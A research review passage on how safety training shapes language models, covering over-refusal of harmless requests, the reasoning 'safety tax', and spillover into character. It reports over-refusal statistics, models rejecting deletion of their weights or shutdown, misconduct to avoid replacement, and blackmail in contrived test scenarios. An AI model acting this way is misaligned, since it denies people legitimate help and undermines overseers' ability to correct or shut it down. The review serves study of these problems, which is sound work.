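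This is consistent with triggers causing over-refusal, but it is weak evidence. The last hidden state of a request largely determines how the response begins, and this model refused nearly all the triggers. Any request it was about to refuse might therefore have a hidden state similar to theirs, even if the triggers didn't cause the refusal. Measuring the similarity before the safety training and using it to predict which requests the trained model will refuse would avoid this problem.

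The retraining experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the training data. Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on the same refusals plus either about 22,000 harmless Alpaca instructions or 248 harmless examples made from the triggers and paired with helpful answers. All columns except the last give the percentage of harmless requests refused. JailbreakBench includes harmless requests that mirror its harmful ones.

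| Model and harmless data | Koala chat | JailbreakBench | GSM8K | SQL | OR-Bench, hard set | Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before | 5.0 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 57.2 | 96 | 95.75 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3, trigger-matched | 21.1 | 56 | 0.99 | 5.4 | 59.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5, before | 3.3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10.4 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 43.3 | 90 | 30.4 | 74.1 | 99.6 | 0.5 |
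| Qwen2.5, trigger-matched | 15.0 | 75 | 0 | 0.8 | 51.6 | 4.9 |

The 248 matched examples nearly eliminated the refusals of arithmetic problems seen with Alpaca, even though they include no dedicated set of arithmetic problems. Pairing harmful requests with matched harmless ones may keep features common to all requests from gaining much weight, as it did in the toy model.

The matched data worked much less well on near inputs. Both models still refused more than half of the harmless JailbreakBench requests and more than half of the hard OR-Bench set. They also answered more harmful requests than the models trained with Alpaca did.

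### Why other studies found flat benchmarks

Xue and colleagues do not give the loss weight or the number of passes for the retraining, but they say they follow Qi and colleagues, whose setup allows an estimate. Qi and colleagues used 256 safety examples and α = 0.2, implemented by putting 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones in every batch. Ten passes over the safety examples take 256 × 10 / 16 = 160 steps, during which the model trains on 160 × 64 = 10,240 harmless examples.

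| | Safety-Tuned LLaMAs | Trigger study, Alpaca | Trigger study, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained only | Chat model with refusals removed | Chat model with refusals removed |
| Safety examples | 2,000 | 256 | 256 |
| Times the model sees each one | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless examples | 20,000 | About 22,000 | 248 |
| Times the model sees each one | 4 | 0.5 | 41 |
| Safety share of all examples seen | 9% | 20% | 20% |
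| Weight of one safety example relative to one harmless example | 1 | 21 | 0.24 |

In the trigger study, each safety example counted about 21 times as much as an Alpaca example, and more than half of the Alpaca examples probably never appeared in training. But refusals made up only about twice as large a share of training as in the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, where the model was trained on more refusals in total (up to 8,000, compared with 2,560 in the trigger study). The weighting probably contributed to the rise from 0 to 96 percent, but it can't easily explain it alone.

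The starting model may matter more. A model that has only been pretrained learns to follow instructions from the Alpaca examples, so they push it strongly toward answering. A chat model already answers such instructions well, so its loss on them may be low, while its loss on refusals is high because it has been trained not to refuse. The refusals would then cause most of the change in the early steps.

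The training method also affects which harmless requests a model refuses. Xue and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 model by reinforcement learning, again with Alpaca, and penalized it for moving away from its original behavior. The resulting model refused none of the arithmetic problems and 2.1 percent of the SQL requests, but it still refused 98.5 percent of OR-Bench's hard set. A developer who tested only OR-Bench would have seen almost no difference between this model and the one that refused nearly all arithmetic.

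Repetition might explain why the matched data worked so well, because the model saw each matched example about 41 times. Xue and colleagues tested harmless data built from the reworded triggers, which helps check this explanation. With level 2 and level 3 rewordings, the Llama 3 model refused 54.6 and 60.3 percent of the Koala requests, about as many as with Alpaca, compared with 21.1 percent with the original triggers. If the reworded sets were about as large as the original one, the benefit for chat requests came from the close match, not repetition. They report no arithmetic results for this comparison.

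Scoring errors probably don't explain the arithmetic refusals. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords such as "Sorry, I cannot", but the same search found none before training and very few with the matched data. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) audited a different keyword list and found 4 false positives among 4,500 outputs, with none among the 1,500 on mathematics. The model might still have apologized and then solved the problem, which accuracy scores or a judge model could rule out.

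The three multiple-choice tests in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs can't detect refusals. The Tülu 3 ablation is better evidence because the model had to write out its GSM8K solutions. Its score rose by only 0.7 points without the safety data, so the data can't have caused more than a handful of refusals unless it also made the model better at arithmetic. The balanced training mix also contained plenty of mathematics. Safety data therefore seems to cause widespread refusals of arithmetic problems only when the rest of the training recipe is unfavorable. Running the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs recipe on a chat model and scoring GSM8K for refusals would show how much the starting model contributes to them.

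### Safety-trained reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can also become overcautious. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and two versions of it with added safety training. The original refused 4 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (1.6 percent). The version trained with the SafePATH method refused 103 (41.2 percent), and the one trained on the STAR-1 dataset refused 91 (36.4 percent). Reasoning first evidently doesn't prevent a model from reacting to a single word. In an example from *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), a STAR-1 model refused a harmless request because it contained "weed".

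Safety data on one subject can have the same effect. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests, which raised its refusal rate on them from 9 to 85 percent. Its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, most of which have nothing to do with politics, rose from 2 to 74 percent. The training also nearly eliminated unsafe responses to a broader set of harmful requests, so the model had learned to refuse far more than political requests.

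Safety training methods differ in whether they make reasoning models refuse more harmless requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that the R2D method substantially increases these refusals, while SafeChain reduces them but gives little protection against harmful requests. *SAVeR²* (2026) found the same weakness in SafeChain. The form of the safety responses also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on the reasons for refusing turned down fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements.

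### Refusal rates of frontier models

The older tests have become easy for leading models. In August 2026, Jordan ran prompts from several over-refusal tests on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

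Refusal rates can be much higher in settings that XSTest doesn't cover. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a robot that assists patients. The models refused 11.9 percent of the instructions on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5 percent.

Some refusals come from classifiers, separate programs that companies run to block a request before the model can answer it. On OR-Bench's hard set, Jordan found that a classifier blocked 17.4 percent of the prompts sent to Opus 5 and that the model itself refused another 6.2 percent. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, recorded refusals on 41 to 80 percent of its items for four Claude models, and 99.4 percent of these refusals cited restrictions on cybersecurity content. On the puzzles in *EnigmaForge* (2026),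 a filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1 and none by GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers will block some harmless uses and describes this as a deliberate safety margin.

A user gets no answer whether the model refuses a request or a separate classifier blocks it, but only the model's own refusals can show spillover from its safety examples. Researchers should log classifier blocks separately, as Jordan did, or run the test on open models without a filter.

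## What happens when safety training follows reasoning training

Bianchi and colleagues and the Tülu 3 team mixed safety examples with their other training data, and most benchmark scores barely changed. Developers of reasoning models often add safety training as a separate final stage, because learning to reason at length tends to weaken a model's refusals. That final stage can sharply reduce the model's reasoning ability.

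### Why the order matters

When safety examples are mixed with ordinary training examples, the ordinary examples correct damage to the model's other abilities as it happens. If a refusal example changes the weights in a way that makes the model worse at mathematics, the loss on the mathematics examples rises, their gradients grow, and the next batches push the weights back. This correction doesn't happen in a stage that contains only safety examples.

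A made-up example with a single weight shows how large the difference can be. Let w be the distance the model has moved along a direction that reasoning depends on, and let the loss on reasoning problems be w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0. Suppose every safety example pushes w upward with a gradient of size 1. If safety examples make up 10 percent of the mixture, the average step is

η(0.1 − 0.9w)

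and w settles at 0.11. In a safety-only stage every step is η, whatever w is. With η = 0.01, w reaches 1 after 100 steps, and the reasoning loss is 0.5, about 80 times the loss at which the mixture settles. In a real model the push weakens once the model refuses reliably, so the drift does end, but damage to reasoning does nothing to slow it.

### The Safety Tax study

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a separate safety stage on three reasoning models with 32 billion weights each: s1.1, LIMO, and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model, R1. All three started from the same instruction-tuned Qwen model. The researchers trained all of each model's weights for five passes on only 1,000 safety examples, with no other data.

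One study compared two safety training datasets. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model first reasons about the request for several paragraphs.

The reasoning benchmarks were AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 competition problems). The last column of the table gives the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

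| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.9 points. The resulting model did worse on all three tests than the Qwen model that never had reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points.

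For the other two models, the study reports GPQA alone:

| Model | GPQA before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful answers before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

The study reports that DirectRefusal lowered these models' accuracy by 15.16 and 14.64 points. The scores fit a 198-question version of GPQA, so the losses are 30 and 29 questions. The difference between two scores on a test of that size has a standard error of about 5 points, which makes the DirectRefusal losses about three standard errors. The 1-point loss after SafeChain is only two questions and may be noise. LIMO had the worst result from SafeChain, losing 8 points without becoming any safer.

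*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in smaller models. DirectRefusal lowered a 7-billion-weight model's AIME24 score from 46.7 to 26.7 and its GPQA score from 54.6 to 38.9. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 52.5 to 52.7, so a developer who tested only on MMLU would have missed these losses.

*SafeChain* (2025), which introduced that dataset, reports that training on it preserves mathematics and coding performance. Huang and colleagues dispute this, but they trained on only 1,000 of the dataset's harmful prompts and mostly tested other models. They suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little performance because another model in the R1 family wrote SafeChain's responses, so the text was already familiar.

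That is one possible cause of the tax. The model may also learn to reason less, and safety updates may overwrite weights that reasoning depends on. All three could happen at once.

### Short reasoning and missing reasoning

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, varied the reasoning that comes before a refusal. They trained four reasoning models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful prompts and 100 harmless examples, then tested them on MATH500, AIME24 and the programming test LiveCodeBench. Averaging their results over the four models gives:

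| Reasoning before the refusal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.8 |
| Long, written by DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7 |
| Short, written by GPT-4o | 63.7 |
| A checklist of harms, filled in by GPT-4o | 64.1 |
| None | 56.0 |

Safety examples with short reasoning lowered scores no more than examples with long reasoning. Examples without reasoning lowered them much more, but unevenly across math and coding. The 32-billion-parameter model fell from 92.2 to 52.2 on MATH500, while its coding score rose slightly. A Qwen3 model lost 38 points on coding but under 2 on MATH500. A general loss of reasoning ability should have lowered both scores, so perhaps each model learned to skip its reasoning on certain kinds of prompt.

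Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, ran a more controlled test by having each model write its own safety responses. When they removed the reasoning from the refusals but kept it for harmless prompts, accuracy fell by 3.5 points for a DeepSeek model and 2 points for the smallest Qwen3 model. Unfamiliar text can't explain these losses, because each model had written the remaining words itself. The losses were far smaller than the 31 points in the Safety Tax study, so missing reasoning probably explains only part of that drop.

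### Responses unlike the model's own

In February 2026, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to make safety data more familiar by having the model rewrite it before training:

1. The model reads the reasoning in each safety example and expresses it in its own words, then does the same with the final response.
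2. A filter rejects rewrites that run past 5,000 tokens or comment on the rewriting task, and restores the original text in their place.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the result, with the same settings as for the original data.

The table shows the average accuracy of a small version of s1.1 on four reasoning tests. It scored 57.8 before any safety training.

| Safety set | Original responses | Rewritten responses | Share of the loss recovered |
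|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |

Rewriting DirectRefusal hardly reduced its safety benefit. The model gave harmful answers to 1.9 percent of the BeaverTails prompts after training on the rewritten data, compared with 1.2 percent after training on the original data and 55.1 percent before safety training. For the s1.1 model with 32 billion weights, rewriting the data raised accuracy from 47.0 to 60.1 percent, still below the 68.4 percent it had before safety training.

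This is good evidence that the wording of safety data affects how much reasoning ability a model loses, but not that familiarity is the reason. DirectRefusal repeats one sentence and R1-ACT follows a fixed formula, so rewriting them makes them more varied and probably longer, as well as more familiar. STAR-1 already contains detailed reasoning about each request, and rewriting it recovered only a fifth of the loss.

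When Xie and colleagues increased the amount of original DirectRefusal data from 100 to 600 examples, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent, and the model's answers became less similar to those it gave before training. They take this as evidence that a shift away from the model's usual text causes the drop in accuracy. But a model that starts getting problems wrong will write different answers whatever the cause. In a second series, they gradually replaced the 600 original examples with rewritten ones, and accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 percent. The two series seem to give different scores for 600 original examples, 16.4 and 29.0 percent, so smaller differences between single runs are weak evidence.

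Swapping responses between two models is a better test of familiarity. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and a DeepSeek model of similar size respond to the same prompts, then trained each model on the other's responses. Qwen3 lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy, compared with 0.5 when it trained on its own responses. Some of that loss may come from imitating a weaker reasoner, since the data included harmless prompts and the DeepSeek model's average was 11 points lower than Qwen3's. However, the DeepSeek model also got worse after training on responses from the stronger Qwen3.

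Training on unfamiliar text doesn't always harm a model's reasoning. Lee and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 7.35 on STAR-1 and 1.55 on its own responses, yet its reasoning accuracy was 64.9 before training on STAR-1 and 65.0 after. Zhang and colleagues trained models on GPT-4o's short reasoning, which was also unfamiliar to those models, and the models' scores fell by about a point on average.

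Training a model on safety examples written by a different model can also make it overcautious. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested this on a model that reasons about images. One set of these examples cut the success rate of attacks from 58.1 to 2.8 percent, but raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 30.7 to 71.7 percent.

### Updates that interfere with reasoning

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data but changed the training method. Full fine-tuning made three DeepSeek models safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, made them about as safe while preserving most of their reasoning ability. Both methods used the same training responses, so brief or unfamiliar refusals aren't enough to cause a large loss of reasoning ability.

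The proposed explanation is that full fine-tuning may make extra changes that do nothing for safety but disturb weights needed for reasoning. It changed most layers of the largest model in roughly 40 to 100 independent directions, as measured by stable rank, but a LoRA update limited to one direction per weight matrix was enough to teach refusal.

They support this with a simplified linear model in which, apart from a small remainder, the damage to an existing ability is at most

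C × Δ/d

Here C sets the scale of the loss on the old ability, Δ is the number of extra directions the update has beyond what the safety task needs, and d is the effective number of directions the old ability is spread over. One extra direction causes a loss of at most 0.8 percent of C when d = 118.5, a simulated value, and at most 83 percent when d = 1.2. LoRA should therefore damage complex abilities less than simple ones. This is consistent with a test of instruction following in a small chat model, where LoRA did not give a good trade-off, though the number of directions that ability occupies was not measured.

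LoRA may also change the model less overall, and results at different learning rates (step sizes) suggest that the amount of change matters. Zhang and colleagues got the best balance between safety and reasoning at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and saw a marked decline in reasoning at higher rates. Huang's and Xie's teams both used ten times that rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, for full fine-tuning. Zhang's 7-billion-weight model kept its reasoning accuracy with 100 to 2,000 safety examples, whereas the accuracy of Xie's model had collapsed by 600 examples. The models and data also differed, but overly aggressive training could account for much of the gap.

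Safety training that preserves a model's reasoning can still make it refuse harmless prompts. When Lee and colleagues applied DirectRefusal with LoRA to seven models, each model's average reasoning accuracy changed by between −4.7 and +1.9 points. Qwen3-8B gained the most, but its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 0.4 to 37.6 percent.

### Safety training with verifiable rewards

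Reinforcement learning trains the model only on responses it wrote itself. It writes several for each prompt, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) combines this with reasoning problems in the same training step, which also restores the balance between safety and reasoning training that a separate safety stage lacks.

The method begins with a short round of fine-tuning on 100 prompts, which teaches the model to assess safety as it reasons. It then selects problems of moderate difficulty, since a model learns little from prompts it already handles well. A program can check mathematics answers and run code, but the safety rewards are less objective. Using guidance that another model wrote for each prompt, GPT-4o grades whether the reasoning assesses the request, whether the response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer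 agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. The method also uses gradient projection to remove the part of a safety update that conflicts with reasoning.

Average accuracy over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for the smallest model, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for the middle one and rose from 73.3 to 73.8 for the largest. The middle model's average changed little, but its score on LiveCodeBench fell by 6 points, or ten of 166 problems. For the full R1 model, with 671 billion weights, the main comparison includes only MMLU, where accuracy fell from 86.6 to 85.3. MMLU scores barely changed even in models that lost much of their reasoning ability after training on DirectRefusal.

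Removing the reasoning problems from training lowered the middle model's MATH500 score from 93.1 to 90.6 and its LiveCodeBench score from 33.7 to 30.1. These drops are consistent with ordinary data preserving other abilities, but the coding difference is only six problems. A standard reinforcement learning method with a single safety reward lost 0.9 to 3.8 points on average across the three models. Most of the improvement over DirectRefusal may therefore come from reinforcement learning itself, with the additional components adding a few points.

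The near-zero loss in reasoning ability came with more refusals of harmless requests. The middle model's reported safety scores match those of a version trained without harmless prompts, which refused 47.7 percent of requests across three over-refusal tests. Adding harmless prompts to its training reduced this to 22.3 percent, still far above the original model's 4.7 percent.

The size of the safety tax therefore depends heavily on how developers write the responses and update the weights, and safety training doesn't have to cause a large one. Better recipes reduce it to a few points, which is often too small to distinguish from zero with a single run. Over-refusal is harder to avoid, although *SafeSteer* (2026) describes one case where training avoided it. The teacher model refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student trained from it did not become overcautious.

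### How to tell lost ability from missing answers

The low scores in the rewriting experiment probably include refusals and answers that ran out of space as well as mistakes, so they likely overstate the loss of mathematical ability. After training on the original DirectRefusal data, the model answered only 49.8 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 100 percent before. Xie and colleagues say it kept repeating phrases such as "I should not answer this question", and they use this to explain why its answers to mathematics problems changed so much.

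They also limited each response to 5,000 tokens, including the reasoning. Even before safety training, the small s1.1 model scored 28.7 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, half the score of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, probably because its long reasoning often hit the limit. After training on R1-ACT, it scored 4.3. Random guessing would score about 10, since most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 4.3 suggests that many answers were missing or unreadable.

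Four checks help separate these cases:

1. Save every response and sort the failures into refusals, missing answers, answers given without reasoning, and mistakes made after reasoning.
2. Raise the token limit until few responses run out of space.
3. Report the share of problems that received an answer, and compare accuracy on the problems both models answered. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* does both when it compares unsafe answers with reasoning switched on and off.
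4. Make the original model skip its reasoning, as in the ZeroThink method that Jeung and colleagues tested, which closes the reasoning section immediately. If its score drops to that of the safety-trained model, skipped reasoning could explain the loss. Then supply the first few words of reasoning to the safety-trained model. If its accuracy recovers, it still has the ability.

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems before safety training. Afterward, it solves 60, gets 10 wrong, refuses 25 and runs out of space on 5. Its overall accuracy falls by 30 points. If the original model solved 65 of the 70 problems that the new model answered, accuracy on those problems fell by 5 out of 70, or about 7 points. The comparison has to use the same 70 problems for both models because the 30 that the new model didn't answer may be harder than average.

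Researchers should report gains in reasoning performance as well as losses. *SAVeR²* defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance and counts any improvement as zero. Because scores are noisy, this makes the average tax positive even when performance hasn't changed. That average is about 0.4 times the standard error of the difference, or 2 points on a 198-question test.

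## How to look for changes in character and conduct

Benchmarks that measure correctness and tests for over-refusal can miss changes in a model's conduct. Suppose a user asks for help writing to a roommate about unpaid rent. One model drafts the message, and another drafts the same message but adds a warning about legal risks and suggests seeing a counselor. The two models would score the same on both tests because neither refused or made a mistake, but most users would notice the difference within a few conversations.

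Counting refusals can miss most of a change in conduct. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compares a baseline model with one that was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. The baseline had the same amount of ordinary training. On everyday chats, the refusal rate rose only from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But on prompts that both models answered, the new model scored higher in 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

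### Measuring traits directly

To find changes in a model's character and conduct, researchers have to score the conduct itself. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) scored 24 traits, including flattery, care for the user, power-seeking and willingness to help with harmful requests. They wrote at least 100 test questions per trait. A judge model decided whether each response gave any evidence about the trait and, if it did, rated the trait from 0 to 100. A second judge model rescored 1,200 responses, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the first judge's.

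The team then raised one trait at a time, for instance by supervised fine-tuning on 50 responses that show it, and measured the other 23. Those typically changed about a quarter as much as the target trait.

Much of this movement had little to do with the chosen trait. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on examples meant to teach nothing in particular, Qwen3.5-9B's traits still shifted about half as much as in typical spillover. Its care for the user fell by 0.34 standard deviations after this neutral training, compared with an average of 0.99 after training on other traits. The model was drifting back toward its pretrained version, as if any fine-tuning removed some of the character its developers had given it.

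If a developer fine-tunes a finished chat model on refusals and it becomes colder, the refusals may not be the cause, because fine-tuning on other examples might have had the same effect. To find out, the developer needs to compare it with a model fine-tuned on the same number of neutral examples, ideally using several random seeds. Hunter and colleagues ran each trait experiment only once, so their individual results are less reliable than the overall pattern.

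### Training examples as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why a few training examples on one subject would change a model's conduct on another. Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that a language model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of characters, because predicting text requires predicting the people in it, and that later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that request, and they predict that training makes the Assistant more like that character.

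Bayes' rule expresses the idea for two candidate characters, A and B:

P(B | data) / P(A | data) = P(B) / P(A) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here rᵢ is the probability that B gives the i-th response divided by the probability that A does. Let A be a considerate helper and B an official who mostly wants to avoid blame, and suppose the Assistant is initially nine times as likely to be A as B. Both would refuse to write a burglary guide. If they would use the same words, r is 1 and the example gives no evidence about which of them the Assistant is. But suppose the refusal includes a stiff paragraph about liability that B is 1.2 times as likely as A to write. Twenty such examples multiply the odds of B by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, which raises the probability of B from 10 to 81 percent.

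Gradient descent doesn't literally do this calculation, and real examples aren't independent. But the persona explanation is useful because it predicts that the effect of a refusal on character depends on how the model refuses and what else it refuses. Refusing to explain how to kill weeds would be much stronger evidence for B than refusing the burglary request.

The persona explanation has had mixed success in predicting spillover. If training selects human-like characters, traits that go together in people should also move together in models. Hunter and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between predictions from human psychology and the spillover they measured after SFT. The correlation was 0.58 when they predicted each trait's change from how it had moved when they trained the same model on other traits, and 0.71 when they used results from other models trained on the same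 data. They call the persona explanation "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive".

A developer can estimate how training a model on one trait will affect its others without training it, by instructing the model in its system prompt to show that trait and then measuring the others. In one study, this predicted the spillover from supervised fine-tuning with a correlation of 0.58. A developer could use the results to choose which traits to test after a full training run.

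### The claim in Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes the character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and explains why the company prefers judgment to strict rules. Anthropic currently believes that training Claude in even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on Claude's understanding of who it is.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when a user discusses an emotional topic, even when that isn't in the person's interest. Claude might generalize from this rule to the belief that it is "the kind of entity that cares more about covering" itself than about meeting the person's needs. Anthropic has a lot of experience training such models, but this is a hypothesis, and the passage offers no data for it.

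The hypothesis is that narrow examples change a model's picture of itself, and that this picture then changes its conduct elsewhere. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) come close to testing the first part with real safety examples. They fine-tuned a small Mistral model on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. In the narrow versions, all the safety examples concerned either harassment or illegal acts.

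Every condition used the same harmful requests, but a larger model revised the responses to fit one of four ethical outlooks. Three came from moral philosophy. Consequentialism judges acts by their results, deontology by whether they follow moral rules, and virtue ethics by the character they express. The fourth was that of an assistant subordinate to human authority. The researchers then asked each model whether it would endorse 360 statements about ethics, such as one about following moral rules regardless of the consequences.

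Models trained on consequentialist answers agreed more with consequentialist statements and less with deontological ones, and models trained on deontological answers did the opposite. The other results are less clear. The original model already agreed with virtue ethics, and one of the subordinate models hedged so much that it rarely agreed with anything. The study also scored how well each model matched its intended outlook, on a scale from 2 to 8. The subordinate models scored 4 and 5, no higher than the average of 5 expected from random rankings.

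This is good evidence that the wording of safety examples can affect the ethical views a model states on subjects those examples don't cover. It's weaker evidence about ordinary refusals, which contain much less moral argument. Also, a model that endorses a statement may not act on it.

*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) supports the second part of the hypothesis. Hao and Ho trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues that define what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or its current running process. They filtered out any mention of preferences, intentions or values. When a maintainer proposed deleting the weights, models trained to identify with their weights rejected the plan 45 percentage points more often than the original models. Models trained to identify with the running process became 52 points more likely to reject a proposal to end it.

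So a self-description alone can change a model's choices. However, the changes were mostly limited to the attribute named in training, and in 14 of 20 comparisons the models became more willing to give up the other attributes. Hao and Ho also gave the models a self-description directly, whereas the concern in the constitution is that a model will infer one from a rule about its behavior.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, an experiment at Anthropic, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of behavioral rules, then fine-tuned them on conversations that follow the rules. One version stated five rules with little explanation, a second also explained the values behind them, and a third instead added many subrules to match the second's length. Models trained on the second or third version showed less misconduct than those trained on the first in scenarios where they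 could act unethically to avoid being replaced.

Explanations did make models less likely to reinterpret their safety policies to justify harmful actions. One Qwen model did this in 20 percent of cases when trained on bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations. This result favors giving reasons, but the subrules' success is evidence against the idea that detailed rules necessarily generalize badly. The experiment measured misconduct, so it can't show whether the models' self-image changed.

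A smaller experiment in the same work shows how much a model's earlier training can affect what it learns from an example. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on identical conversations in which the assistant states cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one model on documents that explain these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explain them by support for America. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Training on the same refusal might likewise make one model more concerned for victims and another more concerned about liability.

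Researchers could test the constitution's example directly by training two models on the same prompts, one to recommend professional help every time and the other to do so only when it is useful. They would then rate both models' conduct on subjects such as coding or travel. The tests should cover a wide range of subjects, since safety training may affect beliefs that few developers would think to check. For example, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, found indirect evidence that safety training makes models less likely to attribute minds to animals and objects or to express spiritual beliefs.

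### Swapping responses between teacher models

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind looked for the origin of three odd behaviors in Gemini 3 Flash in an informal research update in 2026. It measured them as follows:

| Behavior | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | Tell the model repeatedly that it is wrong | Intensity of emotion, from 0 to 10 |
| Date confusion | Ask for summaries of 800 documents dated 2026 | Percentage of responses that doubt the date |
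| Blackmail | Put the model in a contrived scenario where it can blackmail someone | Percentage of runs in which it does |

The team drew 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3 and paired them with four sets of responses. One set was the original Olmo data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The team then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Since only the responses differed, any consistent difference between the resulting models had to come from the responses.

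Blackmail and date confusion persisted after training on Gemini's responses but not after training on Olmo's. With each of the three single teachers, the student's scores roughly followed the teacher's, although students doubted the date less and blackmailed more than their teachers. Negative emotion fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference to it. A single "Gemini personality" would not explain why negative emotion followed a different pattern from the other two behaviors.

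A student can also seem well behaved because it fails to notice an opportunity to misbehave. Olmo 3 almost never recognized that it could use blackmail. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's responses recognized the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, and when it did recognize the opportunity, it was the least likely to take it. Its lower blackmail rate therefore reflects a change in conduct as well as a small change in recognition.

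The team next mixed the two sources at random, using Gemini's responses for some prompts and Olmo's for the rest. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail seemed to emerge with fewer Gemini responses.

Finally, the team selected prompts by what either model's response contained:

| Either Gemini's or Olmo's response | Prompts out of 10,000 |
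|---|---|
| Refuses | 210 |
| Refuses, and the prompt comes from the safety set WildGuardMix | 89 |
| Plays a role | 540 |
| Mentions a date | 734 |
| Mentions that the situation might be a simulation | 2,327 |

For most of these groups, the team trained four models. It trained two on Gemini's responses, but replaced the responses to the selected prompts with Olmo's for one model and removed those prompts for the other. It trained the other two the same way, with Gemini and Olmo swapped.

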